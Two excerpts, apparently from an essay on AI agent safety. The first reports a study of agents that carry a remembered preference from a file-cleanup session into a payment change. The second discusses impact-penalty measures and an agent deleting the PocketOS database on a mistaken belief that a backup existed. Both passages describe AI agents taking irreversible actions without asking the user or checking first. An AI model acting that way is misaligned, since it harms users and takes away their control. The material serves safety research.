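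Agents with a memory can make similar mistakes. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes agents that learn a preference in one harmless session and apply it in another where it doesn't belong. In one test, the agent helps clean up files and later has to change a payment. The researchers test whether what it remembers leads it to act irreversibly without asking the user or running a check that would have revealed a problem. The user may have approved of everything the agent did in the first session.

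The list-free measures have the opposite weakness. Under uniformly random goals, painting over the old portrait has almost no penalty, even though the agent could learn from any language model that the portrait is precious. But an agent can recognize that data is unrecoverable once every copy is gone without knowing what the company does or what its database is for, as long as it knows where the copies are. An agent that wrongly believed PocketOS had a backup elsewhere would have counted the deletion as reversible.
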